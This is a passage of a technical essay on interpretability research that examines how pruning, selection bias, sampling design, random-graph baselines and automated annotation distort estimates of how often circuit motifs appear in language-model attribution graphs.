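The completeness score falls by a third between the first row and the last, while the number of nodes falls by almost nine tenths. Many people would find the graph with 27 nodes the easiest to read, although it has the lowest score. A graph can also score well but explain little. Frozen attention does not count as an error, so a graph like the one for "Aunt Sally" could score well while leaving out the step readers most want to understand. The scores also do not measure whether a person can work out what the features mean.

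Both scores also do not always agree with other measures of quality. The 2025 review describes an experiment on GPT-2 in which further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, with the divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that replacement models built from the original neurons, with a small trained correction, match the original's predictions better than transcoders do, even in a version that reconstructs the model's internal activity less accurately. Both scores also depend on the transcoder's design, and Zhuo and colleagues obtained higher scores on Qwen3-8B-Base with a new design.

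The scores are still useful for comparing transcoders and flagging prompts where the method does badly. Ameisen and colleagues calculated them for 260 randomly chosen passages, which is close to the kind of sample needed to estimate how often a motif occurs. They report average scores for these graphs, but not how many of the graphs a person could understand.

Pruning affects some motifs more than others. The "early attention" pattern exists partly because the algorithm has removed the later-layer nodes at earlier positions. A looser threshold would restore some of them, and fewer graphs would have this shape. Pruning also depends on how negative edges are treated. Ameisen and colleagues usually measure influence by the absolute strength of each edge, but they mention that negative edges can be set to zero instead. Suppressing another node then doesn't count toward a node's influence, so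 the algorithm is more likely to remove nodes that do this.

### "Interesting" and "boring" parts of a graph

The annotator of a readable graph must still choose which parts to describe. Lindsey and colleagues concentrate on the "interesting" circuits, those responsible for the crux of the model's behaviour. They call a large fraction of the remaining features and edges "boring" because their role is basic and obvious. In a graph for an addition problem, many features indicate only that the prompt is about numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output some number. The model needs all of these features, but they do not explain how it gets the right number.

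The simplified diagrams often leave these features out. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams because a diagram may omit parts that the model needs. Omitting these features is reasonable when the purpose is to explain one answer, since a reader who asks how a model adds 36 and 59 doesn't need to be told that it detects the digits.

Because of this omission, the most common patterns may get the least description in a catalogue. "Boring" circuits have one entry in Lindsey and colleagues' list of ten, although they usually account for a large part of the graph. A full inventory might separate the circuits that identify the topic, the language and the type of word that should come next, and some of these could be more common than any named motif. What counts as boring also depends on the question, since features that respond to numbers are central to a study of how a model recognises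 a maths problem.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of related prompts and disregarding the features present in all of them. This would be more consistent than personal judgement, but it would by design remove whatever is most common in the family. Some automated annotation rules have a similar effect because they discard groups of grammatical features.

### How newer tools change the set of readable graphs

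Kamath and colleagues later returned to the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice prompts with a method that explains attention. An attention head gives a score to each earlier position, and the score depends on the activity at that position and at the current one. If both are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · W · kⱼ

Here qᵢ is the contribution of feature i at the current position, kⱼ is the contribution of feature j at the earlier position, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. Further terms account for errors and constant biases. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention to the earlier position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to find which heads to examine.

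On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry the name forward respond to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Another set of heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching a first name with the title before it. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the first set's input, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

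In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer to the option that received them. Kamath and colleagues then tried to trace how these features arise from the question, but error nodes hid the inputs from other words. Solving the attention problem had made only part of the graph readable.

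Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly classifies the statement that a banana is yellow as true and the statement that it is red as false. The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads ("concordance" heads) is active when the colour suits the fruit, and another ("discordance" heads) when it does not. The same heads help the model to accept 18 + 5 = 23 and reject 18 + 6 = 23. Each edge in the original graphs combines the contributions of all the heads, so a reader could not have told the two sets apart. A catalogue based on those graphs would have recorded a frequency of zero for this motif, although the new method found it in the same model for both fruit and arithmetic.

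To assign edges to individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activity at each layer into features. But this makes the edges that run through MLPs nonlinear, and they may be harder to interpret or more specific to the prompt. The researchers had also tried replacing the attention layers with interpretable ones, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. An earlier post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another attempt to replace attention and calls the results "somewhat messy", though some of the new heads seemed to perform induction.

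OpenMOSS, a research group that develops open interpretability tools, has taken the replacement approach further. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which divides attention layers into smaller units that are easier to understand and recovers cleaner versions of known behaviours such as induction. The group combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 to form "Complete Replacement Models", according to the release notes for its software library, *Llamascopium*. The resulting graphs on Neuronpedia show attention units as separate nodes, and Lin and colleagues explain that selecting one shows the pairs of features that directed its attention. An annotator can therefore label and count an induction step that would previously have been an unexplained edge.

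*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (ICML 2026) describes another method, which needs no replacement model. It uses a single run of the original model to identify the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. Transcoder errors should not limit this method, though it may well have blind spots of its own.

If a team traced the same 1,000 prompts twice, first with frozen attention and then with attention nodes, the recorded frequency of induction would almost certainly rise, perhaps by a lot, even though the model had not changed. Other motifs could be recorded less often. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. If one catalogue lists a motif more often than another does, the difference may come from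 the tool, and researchers can check this only by tracing the same prompts with both tools.

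## How selection changes a motif's apparent frequency

Suppose a language model uses a certain motif on 10% of the prompts in a population. If a team traces some of these prompts and publishes the best graphs, the motif's share of the catalogue depends on how common it is and how much it raises or lowers a prompt's chance of being included. These two effects combine simply, so we can calculate how strong the selection must be to produce a given distortion. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

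### The selection ratio

Let p be the prevalence of the motif, a the chance that a prompt with the motif enters the catalogue, and b the chance that a prompt without it does. Out of N prompts, about N × p × a enter with the motif and N × (1 − p) × b enter without it. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the motif in the catalogue:

odds in the catalogue = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Here p/(1 − p) is the true odds of the motif, and a/b is the selection ratio. When the prevalence is 10%, the true odds are 1 to 9. N and the overall strictness of the selection both cancel out, so a team that publishes one prompt in a hundred and a team that publishes one in a million get the same distortion if their selection ratios are the same.

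A prompt has to pass several stages, so a is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the prompt has passed the earlier ones. The same is true of b, so the selection ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage. Suppose researchers are twice as likely to choose a prompt if it has the motif, its graph is three times as likely to be readable, and a readable graph with the motif is 1.5 times as likely to be published. The selection ratio is then 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9.

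| Stage | With the motif | Without the motif | Share with the motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Chosen and traced (20% and 10%) | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| Readable (60% and 20%) | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| Published (15% and 10%) | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The ratios multiply to 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. A motif with 10% prevalence therefore appears in half of the published graphs. No stage looks suspicious by itself, because most of the prompts the researchers choose lack the motif, and 27% of the graphs are readable, close to the quarter that Lindsey and colleagues report.

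Each ratio must be conditional on passing the earlier stages, or the calculation counts the same advantage twice. If graphs with the motif reach publication more often only because they are easier to read, the ratio at the reading stage already includes this advantage, and the ratio at the publication stage is 1.

The next table shows the motif's share of the catalogue for several selection ratios. A ratio below 1 means that selection lowers the motif's share, which might happen if the motif depends on attention and so makes graphs harder to read.

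| True prevalence | Ratio of 1/3 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 56% | 79% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 90% |

Selection can also make the rarer of two motifs appear more common. A motif with a prevalence of 20% and a selection ratio of 1/3 makes up about 8% of the catalogue, while one with a prevalence of 5% and a ratio of 9 makes up about 32%. Even the claim that one motif is more common than another therefore depends on the two having similar selection ratios.

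The formula can also be used to calculate a motif's prevalence from its frequency in a catalogue. If half the graphs in a catalogue show the motif, a selection ratio of 9 implies a prevalence of 10%, and a ratio of 1/3 implies 75%. To find out which is closer to the truth, we would have to look for the motif in the graphs that the researchers dropped. This is possible in one case, for part of the selection, because Patel and colleagues provide their data. Someone could check a random sample of the 990 Wikipedia graphs that they did not review by hand and estimate how much the rating for interest favoured apparent planning.

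### What the unreadable graphs could contain

Even when the selection ratio is unknown, an analyst can calculate how far wrong a figure could be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for problems such as surveys that some people do not answer. The analyst works out the result under the most extreme assumptions about the missing cases, then considers which further assumptions would justify a narrower range.

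Suppose a team draws prompts at random and traces all of them. A quarter of the graphs are readable, and 60% of the readable ones show the motif, which is 0.25 × 0.60 = 15% of the sample. If the model used the motif on none of the prompts with unreadable graphs, the prevalence is 15%. If it used the motif on all of them, the prevalence is 15% + 75% = 90%. The range is as wide as the unreadable share, so tracing ten times as many prompts would not narrow it. Sampling error and annotators' mistakes would widen it.

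The range narrows only if the team is willing to assume something about the unreadable graphs.

| Assumption about the unreadable graphs | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 15% to 90% |
| The motif is no more common than in readable graphs | 15% to 60% |
| The motif is at least as common as in readable graphs | 60% to 90% |
| The odds of the motif are within a factor of three of those in readable graphs | 40% to 76% |
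| The motif is exactly as common as in readable graphs | 60% |

Anyone who quotes the 60% as the motif's prevalence makes the assumption in the last row, often without noticing. Statisticians call this assumption "missing completely at random". A weaker assumption, "missing at random", is that readability is unrelated to the motif among prompts with the same recorded characteristics, such as length and subject.

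The weaker assumption can give a quite different estimate. Suppose half of the prompts are short questions and half are long conversations. Of the short questions, 40% give readable graphs, and 70% of those graphs show the motif. Of the long conversations, 10% give readable graphs, and 20% of those show it. Overall, a quarter of the graphs are still readable and 60% of the readable ones show the motif. But short questions are over-represented among the readable graphs, and giving the two kinds of prompt equal weight reduces the estimate from 60% to 45%.

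Even this assumption is doubtful for attribution graphs, because readability still depends partly on the mechanism among questions of the same length and subject. A researcher cannot adjust for the mechanism in advance, because the graph was supposed to reveal it. Judgements of readability can also be circular, since an annotator may find a graph readable only after recognising a familiar motif in it.

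The one-sided assumptions in the table are easier to defend, but the right one depends on the motif. A direct shortcut from input to output is probably no more common in the unreadable graphs than in the readable ones. For a motif in which attention selects one of several options, the opposite assumption seems more likely to hold, at least in graphs that leave attention unexplained. If a better tool made half of the graphs readable instead of a quarter, the widest range would shrink from 75 percentage points to 50 without any assumption about the unreadable graphs.

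All these ranges apply to prompts the team drew at random. With a hand-picked catalogue, every prompt outside it counts as missing data. If 30 of 50 graphs show a motif and the population contains a million prompts, the motif's prevalence could be anywhere from 0.003% to 99.998%.

### Why a larger catalogue does not help

In the example with a selection ratio of 9, 18 of 36 published graphs show the motif. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. If the team publishes 3,600 graphs selected in the same way, the interval narrows to about 48% to 52%. The true figure of 10% lies outside both intervals because the formula accounts for random sampling error but not for selection that favours one kind of prompt. The larger catalogue therefore makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

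Adding more graphs to a catalogue does not remove the bias caused by even a fairly weak selection preference. With a selection ratio of 1.5, a motif with a prevalence of 10% appears in about 14.3% of the catalogue's graphs. A random sample of 49 prompts would have a typical error of the same size, about 4.3 percentage points, if all its graphs were readable and the annotators made no mistakes. A larger random sample would be more accurate than the catalogue, even if the catalogue were unlimited in size.

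Near-identical prompts create a different problem, because they make a sample look larger than it is. If a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, it will probably do the same for Oakland, so the second graph adds little information about how common the two-step motif is. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

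Here m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the prompts in a family give the same result and 0 if their results are no more alike than those of prompts from different families. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. The figures below assume ten families and a correlation of 0.5.

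| Prompts per family | Total prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| 20 | 200 | 10.5 | 19 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 |

Going from 50 prompts to 1,000 adds only about as much information as three independent prompts would. For a motif present in half of the prompts, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points here, compared with about 7 for 200 independent prompts. The team would learn much more by writing new prompt families than by adding prompts to the existing ones.

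The questions about capitals that Patel and colleagues wrote are an extreme case, because all 100 belong to one family. Their automated method found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in the graphs for 97 of them. This is good evidence about questions of that form. For a claim about factual questions in general, the study is closer to one observation than to a hundred, because it can't show how much the result would vary between families.

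### Prompts as a sample

Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) made a similar argument about psychology experiments that tested many people on a small set of words. The researchers calculated whether their result would probably hold for other people but not whether it would hold for other words, yet they drew conclusions about the language as a whole. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the reason might be a few unusual verbs. Testing another hundred people on the same words would make the difference more statistically significant, but no more likely to apply to verbs in general.

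The researchers had treated people as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger population, and words as a fixed factor, as if the words they tested were the only ones of interest. Clark argued that the analysis should treat both as random whenever the conclusion extends beyond the words tested.

In attribution-graph studies, the model corresponds to the participant and the prompts to the words. Researchers can treat the model as fixed if their claim is only about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the prompts are still a sample. For a claim about language models in general, they also need a sample of models.

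An analysis can properly treat items as fixed if they cover the whole population. Half of the capitals questions do this for the intermediate step, which includes every US state. The result for states so does not have to be generalised to other states, but it still depends on which cities were chosen and how the question was worded.

### How many motifs would chance produce?

Finding a motif in a graph is informative only if the graph could easily have lacked it. This is a serious concern for motifs defined by the shape of their connections. For example, the simplest "convergent paths and shortcuts" motif is a feedforward triple, in which node A affects node B, B affects node C, and A also affects C directly.

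A random graph of 55 ordered nodes, in which each earlier node connects to each later one independently with a probability of 0.1, contains about 26 feedforward triples on average. There are 55 × 54 × 53 / 6 = 26,235 ways to choose three nodes, and each choice forms a feedforward triple with a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the nodes form 11 layers of five and nodes in the same layer cannot connect, the expected number falls to about 21. Finding a few such triples in a graph of this size would be no evidence that training had produced them.

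This size is realistic, since the heavily pruned graphs that Patel and colleagues used for the capitals questions have about 40 to 80 nodes. With the same connection probability, the expected number of triples rises from about 10 for 40 nodes to about 82 for 80 nodes, so a raw count depends strongly on how much of the graph survives pruning. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A random graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 forward edges would have roughly 395,000 feedforward triples.

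Network science defines a motif by comparing a network with shuffled versions of it, which deals with this problem. *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) applied this comparison to every pattern of three or four connected nodes in networks from biology, ecology and engineering. For four-node patterns, the shuffled networks kept the counts of three-node patterns and each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges, so that a large pattern would not look significant merely because it contained a significant smaller one.

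| Network | Pattern | Real count | Shuffled networks (mean ± standard deviation) | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes of the bacterium *E. coli* | Feedforward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | Feedforward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Food web of Little Rock Lake | Chain of three | 3,219 | 3,120 ± 50 | 2.1 |

The food web has by far the highest count and the weakest evidence. The *E. coli* network has only 40 feedforward loops, but that is almost six times the average in its shuffled versions. Milo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method would miss a pattern that is functionally important but not statistically over-represented.

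### The dispute over the baseline

Two years later, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) argued in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* that the shuffled networks were the wrong comparison for some of these systems. Neurons in *C. elegans*, for example, connect mostly to their neighbours. Shuffling ignores distance, so it breaks up local clusters. Three neurons that are close together are likely to form a triangle whether or not triangles are useful to the worm.

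To demonstrate this, they placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with a higher probability for nodes that were closer together. This procedure did not favour any pattern. They then tested for the three patterns that Milo and colleagues had found in the worm, and the network had significantly too many of each compared with 2,000 shuffled versions. They also grew networks by a rule that attaches new nodes to well-connected ones. One variant of this rule produced too many feedforward loops and another produced too few, although neither selected for the loops.

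Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science*. Two members of the group, Itzkovitz and Alon, then tested the role of distance more thoroughly in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They calculated how many small patterns arise when connections depend only on the distance between nodes. They agreed that such networks contain many apparent motifs, but concluded that distance alone does not explain the motifs in several real networks, including networks of neurons.

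The critics were right about the inference, even if the motifs in the worm turn out to serve a purpose. If a motif is more common in the real network than in shuffled versions, the real network is not wired in that particular random way, but this does not show that evolution or training favoured the motif. Later work has found that even small technical choices in defining the random networks matter. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) covers all the ways to connect four nodes that have two, two, one and one connections. The share of these arrangements that form a single connected piece is 1/4, 1/3 or 8/15, depending on which arrangements count as different.

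### A fair baseline for attribution graphs

A fair baseline would preserve the constraints that every attribution graph obeys, whatever the model has learned. The most basic constraint is the direction of the edges. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a feature receives input only from earlier layers and from the same or earlier positions in the text. Error nodes have no incoming edges, and output nodes have no outgoing ones. An ordinary shuffle could create backward edges or loops, which the method cannot produce.

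A baseline that ignores the direction of edges would make feedforward triples look overrepresented. The random graph of 55 nodes has about 26 of them on average. If we spread the same number of edges over all pairs in both directions, the expected number falls to about 20, because a quarter of the triangles become loops in which each node affects the next. A graph with purely random forward wiring would then appear to have a third more feedforward triples than this baseline predicts.

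The model in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) is a good starting point. It keeps the order of the nodes and each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. It goes through the nodes in order and connects each node's outgoing edges to randomly chosen unfilled incoming slots on earlier nodes, because its main example is citations, which point to earlier documents. For attribution graphs, researchers would reverse the direction and add the rules about layers and text positions. The model also allows two edges between the same pair of nodes, which hardly matters in a large network but could distort motif counts in a graph of 55 nodes.

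The objection about distance probably applies here too. If features at the same word or in neighbouring layers are more likely to affect one another, random wiring with that tendency will produce extra triangles. The baseline should therefore preserve the number of edges at each distance across layers and across the text. Pruning keeps the nodes that most influence the output, so it may also favour paths that converge there. To account for this, researchers could shuffle the full graph and then prune each shuffled version in the same way as the original.

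Duplicate features also inflate the count. In the acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, three features respond to the word "Digital" and have positive edges to the same later nodes. If two of those later nodes and all three "Digital" features also affect the answer directly, the count includes six feedforward triples for what a person would call one shortcut. Counting between supernodes would avoid this, but the result would depend on how the annotator grouped the features. As a partial safeguard, Milo and colleagues listed a pattern as a motif only if it occurred at least four times with completely different nodes.

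Preserving more of the original graph does not always make a test better, because fixing the number of edges at each node also fixes some motif counts. A node with four incoming edges always has six pairs of inputs, so the number of places where two nodes feed into a third is the same in every shuffled graph. *Motif Conservation Laws for the Configuration Model* (Wegner, 2014) derives rules of this kind, which also link the counts of different motifs. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (Shao, 2026) shows how easy these rules are to overlook. Shao had interpreted the dominance of one pattern in a network of tourists and sights as a sign of how tourists behave, but withdrew the interpretation after finding that the number of connections at each node completely determined the pattern's dominance.

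No single baseline is sufficient, so it would be sensible to report several. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) compares four ways of shuffling such networks and finds that the interpretation of the same real network depends on which properties the shuffle preserves.

A baseline of this kind would also help estimate prevalence. A team could count a shortcut motif as present only if a graph has more feedforward triples than 95% of its shuffled versions. About 5% of graphs with no real excess would still pass. If the graphs for 30% of a random sample of prompts passed, and the test caught every real excess, the prevalence of a real excess would be about (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 26%. If the test missed some cases, the prevalence would be higher.

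Shuffling edges is less useful for motifs defined by what the features mean, such as planning or a default refusal. An alternative is to randomise the model instead of the graph. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 film-review sentences through it. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal activity to predict whether a review was positive with better-than-chance accuracy. They recommend comparing any finding with the same analysis of a randomised model. For attribution graphs, this would mean training a new transcoder on the randomised model and asking annotators to read its graphs without knowing where they came from. They also suggest using a partly trained model, which might be a more useful comparison because a fully random one would not answer "Austin".

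Annotation also needs its own baseline. When Patel and colleagues tested supernodes, they gave a language model a description of a group of features and had it pick which of ten features belonged to that group. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The model succeeded 67% of the time for human-made groups, but also 22% of the time for random groups, presumably because each description is based on the features in the group.

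## Studies that trace a batch or a corpus of prompts

Some researchers trace a batch of prompts and report a result for all of them. This removes one source of bias, because a dull graph counts as much as a striking one. But the result applies only to prompts like those in the batch, so the rules for choosing prompts determine what it estimates.

### Random passages with filtered tokens

Ameisen and colleagues calculated their average completeness and replacement scores on 260 passages, which are the closest thing to a random sample of text. They took short sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and left out its books. In one passage, apparently from a patent, the model continues "the optical fiber 104 is optically" with "coupled". In another, a line of dialogue, it continues "Good" with "luck". These passages are much more like ordinary text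 than the prompts the team wrote by hand while developing the method, such as "7 14 21 28 35".

The filter on target tokens keeps only correct predictions made with a confidence below 80%. This makes the sample less representative because it excludes every error, and some mechanisms may operate mainly when a model goes wrong. For example, the model may invent an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features when they should have stayed on. Such a motif would be almost absent from this sample, however often it occurred in practice.

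In running text, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the word the author wrote. One of the passages describes students who work in a laboratory "over the summer". If the author had written "over the holidays", a prediction of "summer" would have counted as an error, though it makes sense. The filter therefore also removes many places where the text could reasonably continue in several ways.

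The confidence limit removes the easiest predictions, and it could also overrepresent the "confidence reduction" motif in Lindsey and colleagues' list. If a late feature lowers the probability of the likely next token from 85% to 75%, the token enters the sample because of the motif.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these filters matter. Suppose the model predicts the next token correctly at 5,000 of 10,000 positions in a text, and is at least 80% confident at 2,000 of those. The filters keep the other 3,000 correct predictions. If 20% of them show a motif, the share among all 10,000 positions could be anywhere from 6% to 76%, because nobody has examined the 7,000 removed positions.

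Ameisen and colleagues did not use the sample to count motifs. It comes from their 18-layer research model, which was trained only to continue text and not to act as an assistant, so even a full count of its motifs would be weak evidence of how often a chatbot declines to answer.

On a separate set of 20 prompts, they disabled every feature in the graphs and measured the effect on later features. The influence shown in the graph correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. This suggests that the connections in a graph are fairly reliable on average, which is useful evidence for anyone who wants to count motifs.

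### An annotator that costs a few cents per graph

Until recently, the hours needed to read each graph made a large count impractical. The pipeline that Patel and colleagues built gives this work to GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. It first describes each feature from five snippets of text that activate the feature, along with the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

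1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes supernodes and names them.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and either adds each one to a supernode or leaves it ungrouped. It can create a new supernode, but the instructions say this should be rare.
3. It reviews the result, merges or renames supernodes, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant.

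Annotating a graph this way costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents if it has around 585. Doing so for 1,000 graphs would cost about $50 at the smaller size or $600 at the larger, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 hours of a researcher's time.

Patel and colleagues compared the machine's supernodes with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs from the *circuit-tracer* library. In one test, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a supernode. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human supernodes and 81% for machine-made ones of about the same size. In a second test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a supernode's features. It scored about 82% for both kinds of supernode and 55% for random groups. Two other language models, used as judges, ranked the human, machine and random groups in much the same order.

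These tests measure whether the features in a group belong together. They do not show whether two annotators would find the same steps in a graph, which matters more for counting. For the French prompt about the season after spring, the machine produced a supernode called "say summer", while the human annotator made a broader group for seasons and times of year. Someone counting graphs with a specific step for the answer might count the first version but not the second.

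An experiment with arithmetic shows that a count could be badly wrong. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel routes, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems in Gemma-2-2B and used a language model to sort the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. Of the names, 65% referred to something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, 29% referred to the output of a number, and only 12 names referred to a mechanism of arithmetic.

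Even if those 12 supernodes came from 12 different graphs, someone counting by name would find an arithmetic mechanism in about 6% of the problems. Gemma-2-2B may add numbers differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it presumably has some mechanism for addition. The supernodes still scored 87% and 70% on the two tests on 20 of these graphs, so good scores do not guarantee that the annotator will notice a motif.

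### One hundred questions about capitals

The result that comes closest to measuring how often a named motif occurs is from 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline found a supernode for the correct state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. Patel and colleagues checked the other three by hand. Two contained suitable features that the pipeline had failed to group, and one had no suitable features after pruning.

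This study reports an outcome for every prompt, including the failures, and does not require the model to answer correctly. The researchers also tested the supernodes with interventions. Suppressing the intermediate step made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the answer more likely, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. A filter like the one Ameisen and colleagues used would have excluded the prompts the model answered incorrectly.

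If the 100 prompts were a random sample from a population, 97 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 91.5% to 99% for how often the pipeline finds the step. But all the prompts share one template, so the interval applies at most to other cities in the same sentence. It doesn't cover other kinds of question, such as those about an author or an inventor, which the model might look up in a different way.

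The figure could also include some false positives. The pipeline counts a step as present if a supernode's label contains the name of the state, and a person removed accidental matches. But features for Texas may well be active in almost any sentence about Dallas, including sentences where the state is irrelevant to the model's output. Patel and colleagues do not report how often the pipeline finds a state supernode on such prompts. The interventions partly address this concern, because intervening on an irrelevant group of features should have little effect on the answer.

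The annotator's instructions also favour this motif. In the third phase, GPT-5 mini drops groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the answer, but it must keep any group that is an intermediate step in the reasoning. This is sensible if the aim is to explain the answer, though it makes the pipeline better at finding multi-step reasoning than at finding other things.

### One thousand passages from Wikipedia

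Patel and colleagues' larger study covers many more subjects. Half of its 1,000 prompts are the first 8 to 15 words of a sentence, and the other half also include the preceding sentence. The researchers used several rules to determine which passages and tokens were eligible.

| Rule | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|
| Articles come first from searches on chosen topics, such as jazz, the Cold War and the Solar System, and then from random pages | Favours the subjects on the list |
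| The model's top prediction must match the next word in the article | Removes all errors and many reasonable alternatives |
| The probability of that prediction must be at most 80% | Removes easy predictions |
| The next token cannot be a function word (such as "the" or "of"), punctuation or a short fragment | Removes most predictions about grammar |
| The prompt cannot end on a word that forces a function word next | Removes more predictions about grammar |
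| Each article can supply at most five prompts | Limits near-duplicates |

The last rule improves the sample, and each of the others has a good reason. Together they are so strict that only a few percent of the candidates passed. The selection may also have favoured tokens for which the top prediction had a probability near 40%. In the nine printed examples that include a preceding sentence, this probability always lies between 39% and 44%, which would be a surprising coincidence if the only limit on it were a ceiling of 80%.

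The researchers then ran all 1,000 prompts through the pipeline, which pruned each graph to about its 40 to 80 most influential nodes. GPT-5.4, a larger model, rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and the researchers reviewed ten of them and presented two. One was the river example of apparent planning. The other came from the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the traced model continued with "Animated". Its graph has separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that the model represented several possible answers at once.

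The researchers reviewed only ten of the 1,000 graphs and found two interesting, so at least two of the 1,000 were interesting to them. The resulting figure of 0.2% is not a reliable estimate of how many graphs are interesting, because it depends on how many were reviewed. It could not have exceeded 1% with ten reviewed, whatever the other 990 contained, but could have reached 10% if they had reviewed a hundred. Even a complete count would not have given the prevalence of any one motif, because it would have combined planning, parallel answers and anything else that caught the researchers' attention.

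The result looks very different from the "about a quarter" of prompts that gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight. The two studies used different models and tools, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much hand-picked prompts help. "Satisfying" is also probably a lower standard than "worth publishing".

### How the search favours known motifs

The annotator's instructions forbid groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances", and the third phase dissolves any that appear anyway. This makes the diagrams cleaner, because grammatical features are active in almost every sentence and rarely explain why the model chose one noun over another.

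The rule, though, removes part of what a researcher counting motifs would want to measure. Lindsey and colleagues list the storage of important information on full stops and line breaks as a motif, but the annotator has instructions to ignore punctuation. The rule also fits poorly with three of the 15 human-annotated graphs, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "The girls that the teacher sees" with the right form of the verb. The instructions allow an exception when the prompt is about grammar, but they also list "say 'is'" among the groups that are never valid.

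GPT-5.4 then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria. Four of them come with examples from earlier case studies:

| Criterion | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|
| A hidden intermediate concept or several steps of reasoning | The unstated "Texas" between Dallas and Austin |
| Parallel or competing computations | The two routes in addition, and planning several candidate words |
| Abstraction beyond the words of the prompt | Features that work across languages |
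| An unexpected mechanism | A written chain of reasoning that does not match the model's computation |
| Any other interesting structure | None |

A graph that resembles one of these examples has an obvious way to score high, while one with an unfamiliar motif has to qualify as unexpected or meet the last criterion. Suppose a familiar motif and a new one each occur in 50 of the 1,000 graphs, and the rater gives high scores to half of the graphs with the familiar motif and a tenth of those with the new one. The shortlist then contains 25 graphs with the familiar motif and 5 with the new one, although the two motifs are equally common. Both published graphs fit the second criterion, which mentions planning as well as competing answers.

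The rater is also given only the names of the supernodes and descriptions of some influential features, not the connections between them. That is enough to guess that "river" features prepare for "Fork of the Flathead River", but not to recognise a motif defined by its connections, such as a path that skips an intermediate step.

This does little harm in a search for graphs that deserve a closer look, and the last two criteria leave some room for discoveries. It would become a problem if researchers combined the results of many such searches and concluded that models mostly use the motifs described in 2025.

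### Probe prompting

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) presents a different kind of annotator, extending the method Birardi first tried on capitals. A language model writes four or five variations of the original prompt, called probes, and the pipeline records how each feature responds to them. Fixed rules then assign the feature to one of four roles. For example, a feature that always peaks on the word "Texas" is labelled a detector for Texas, while one that peaks on small words just before "capital" is labelled a feature for saying "capital".

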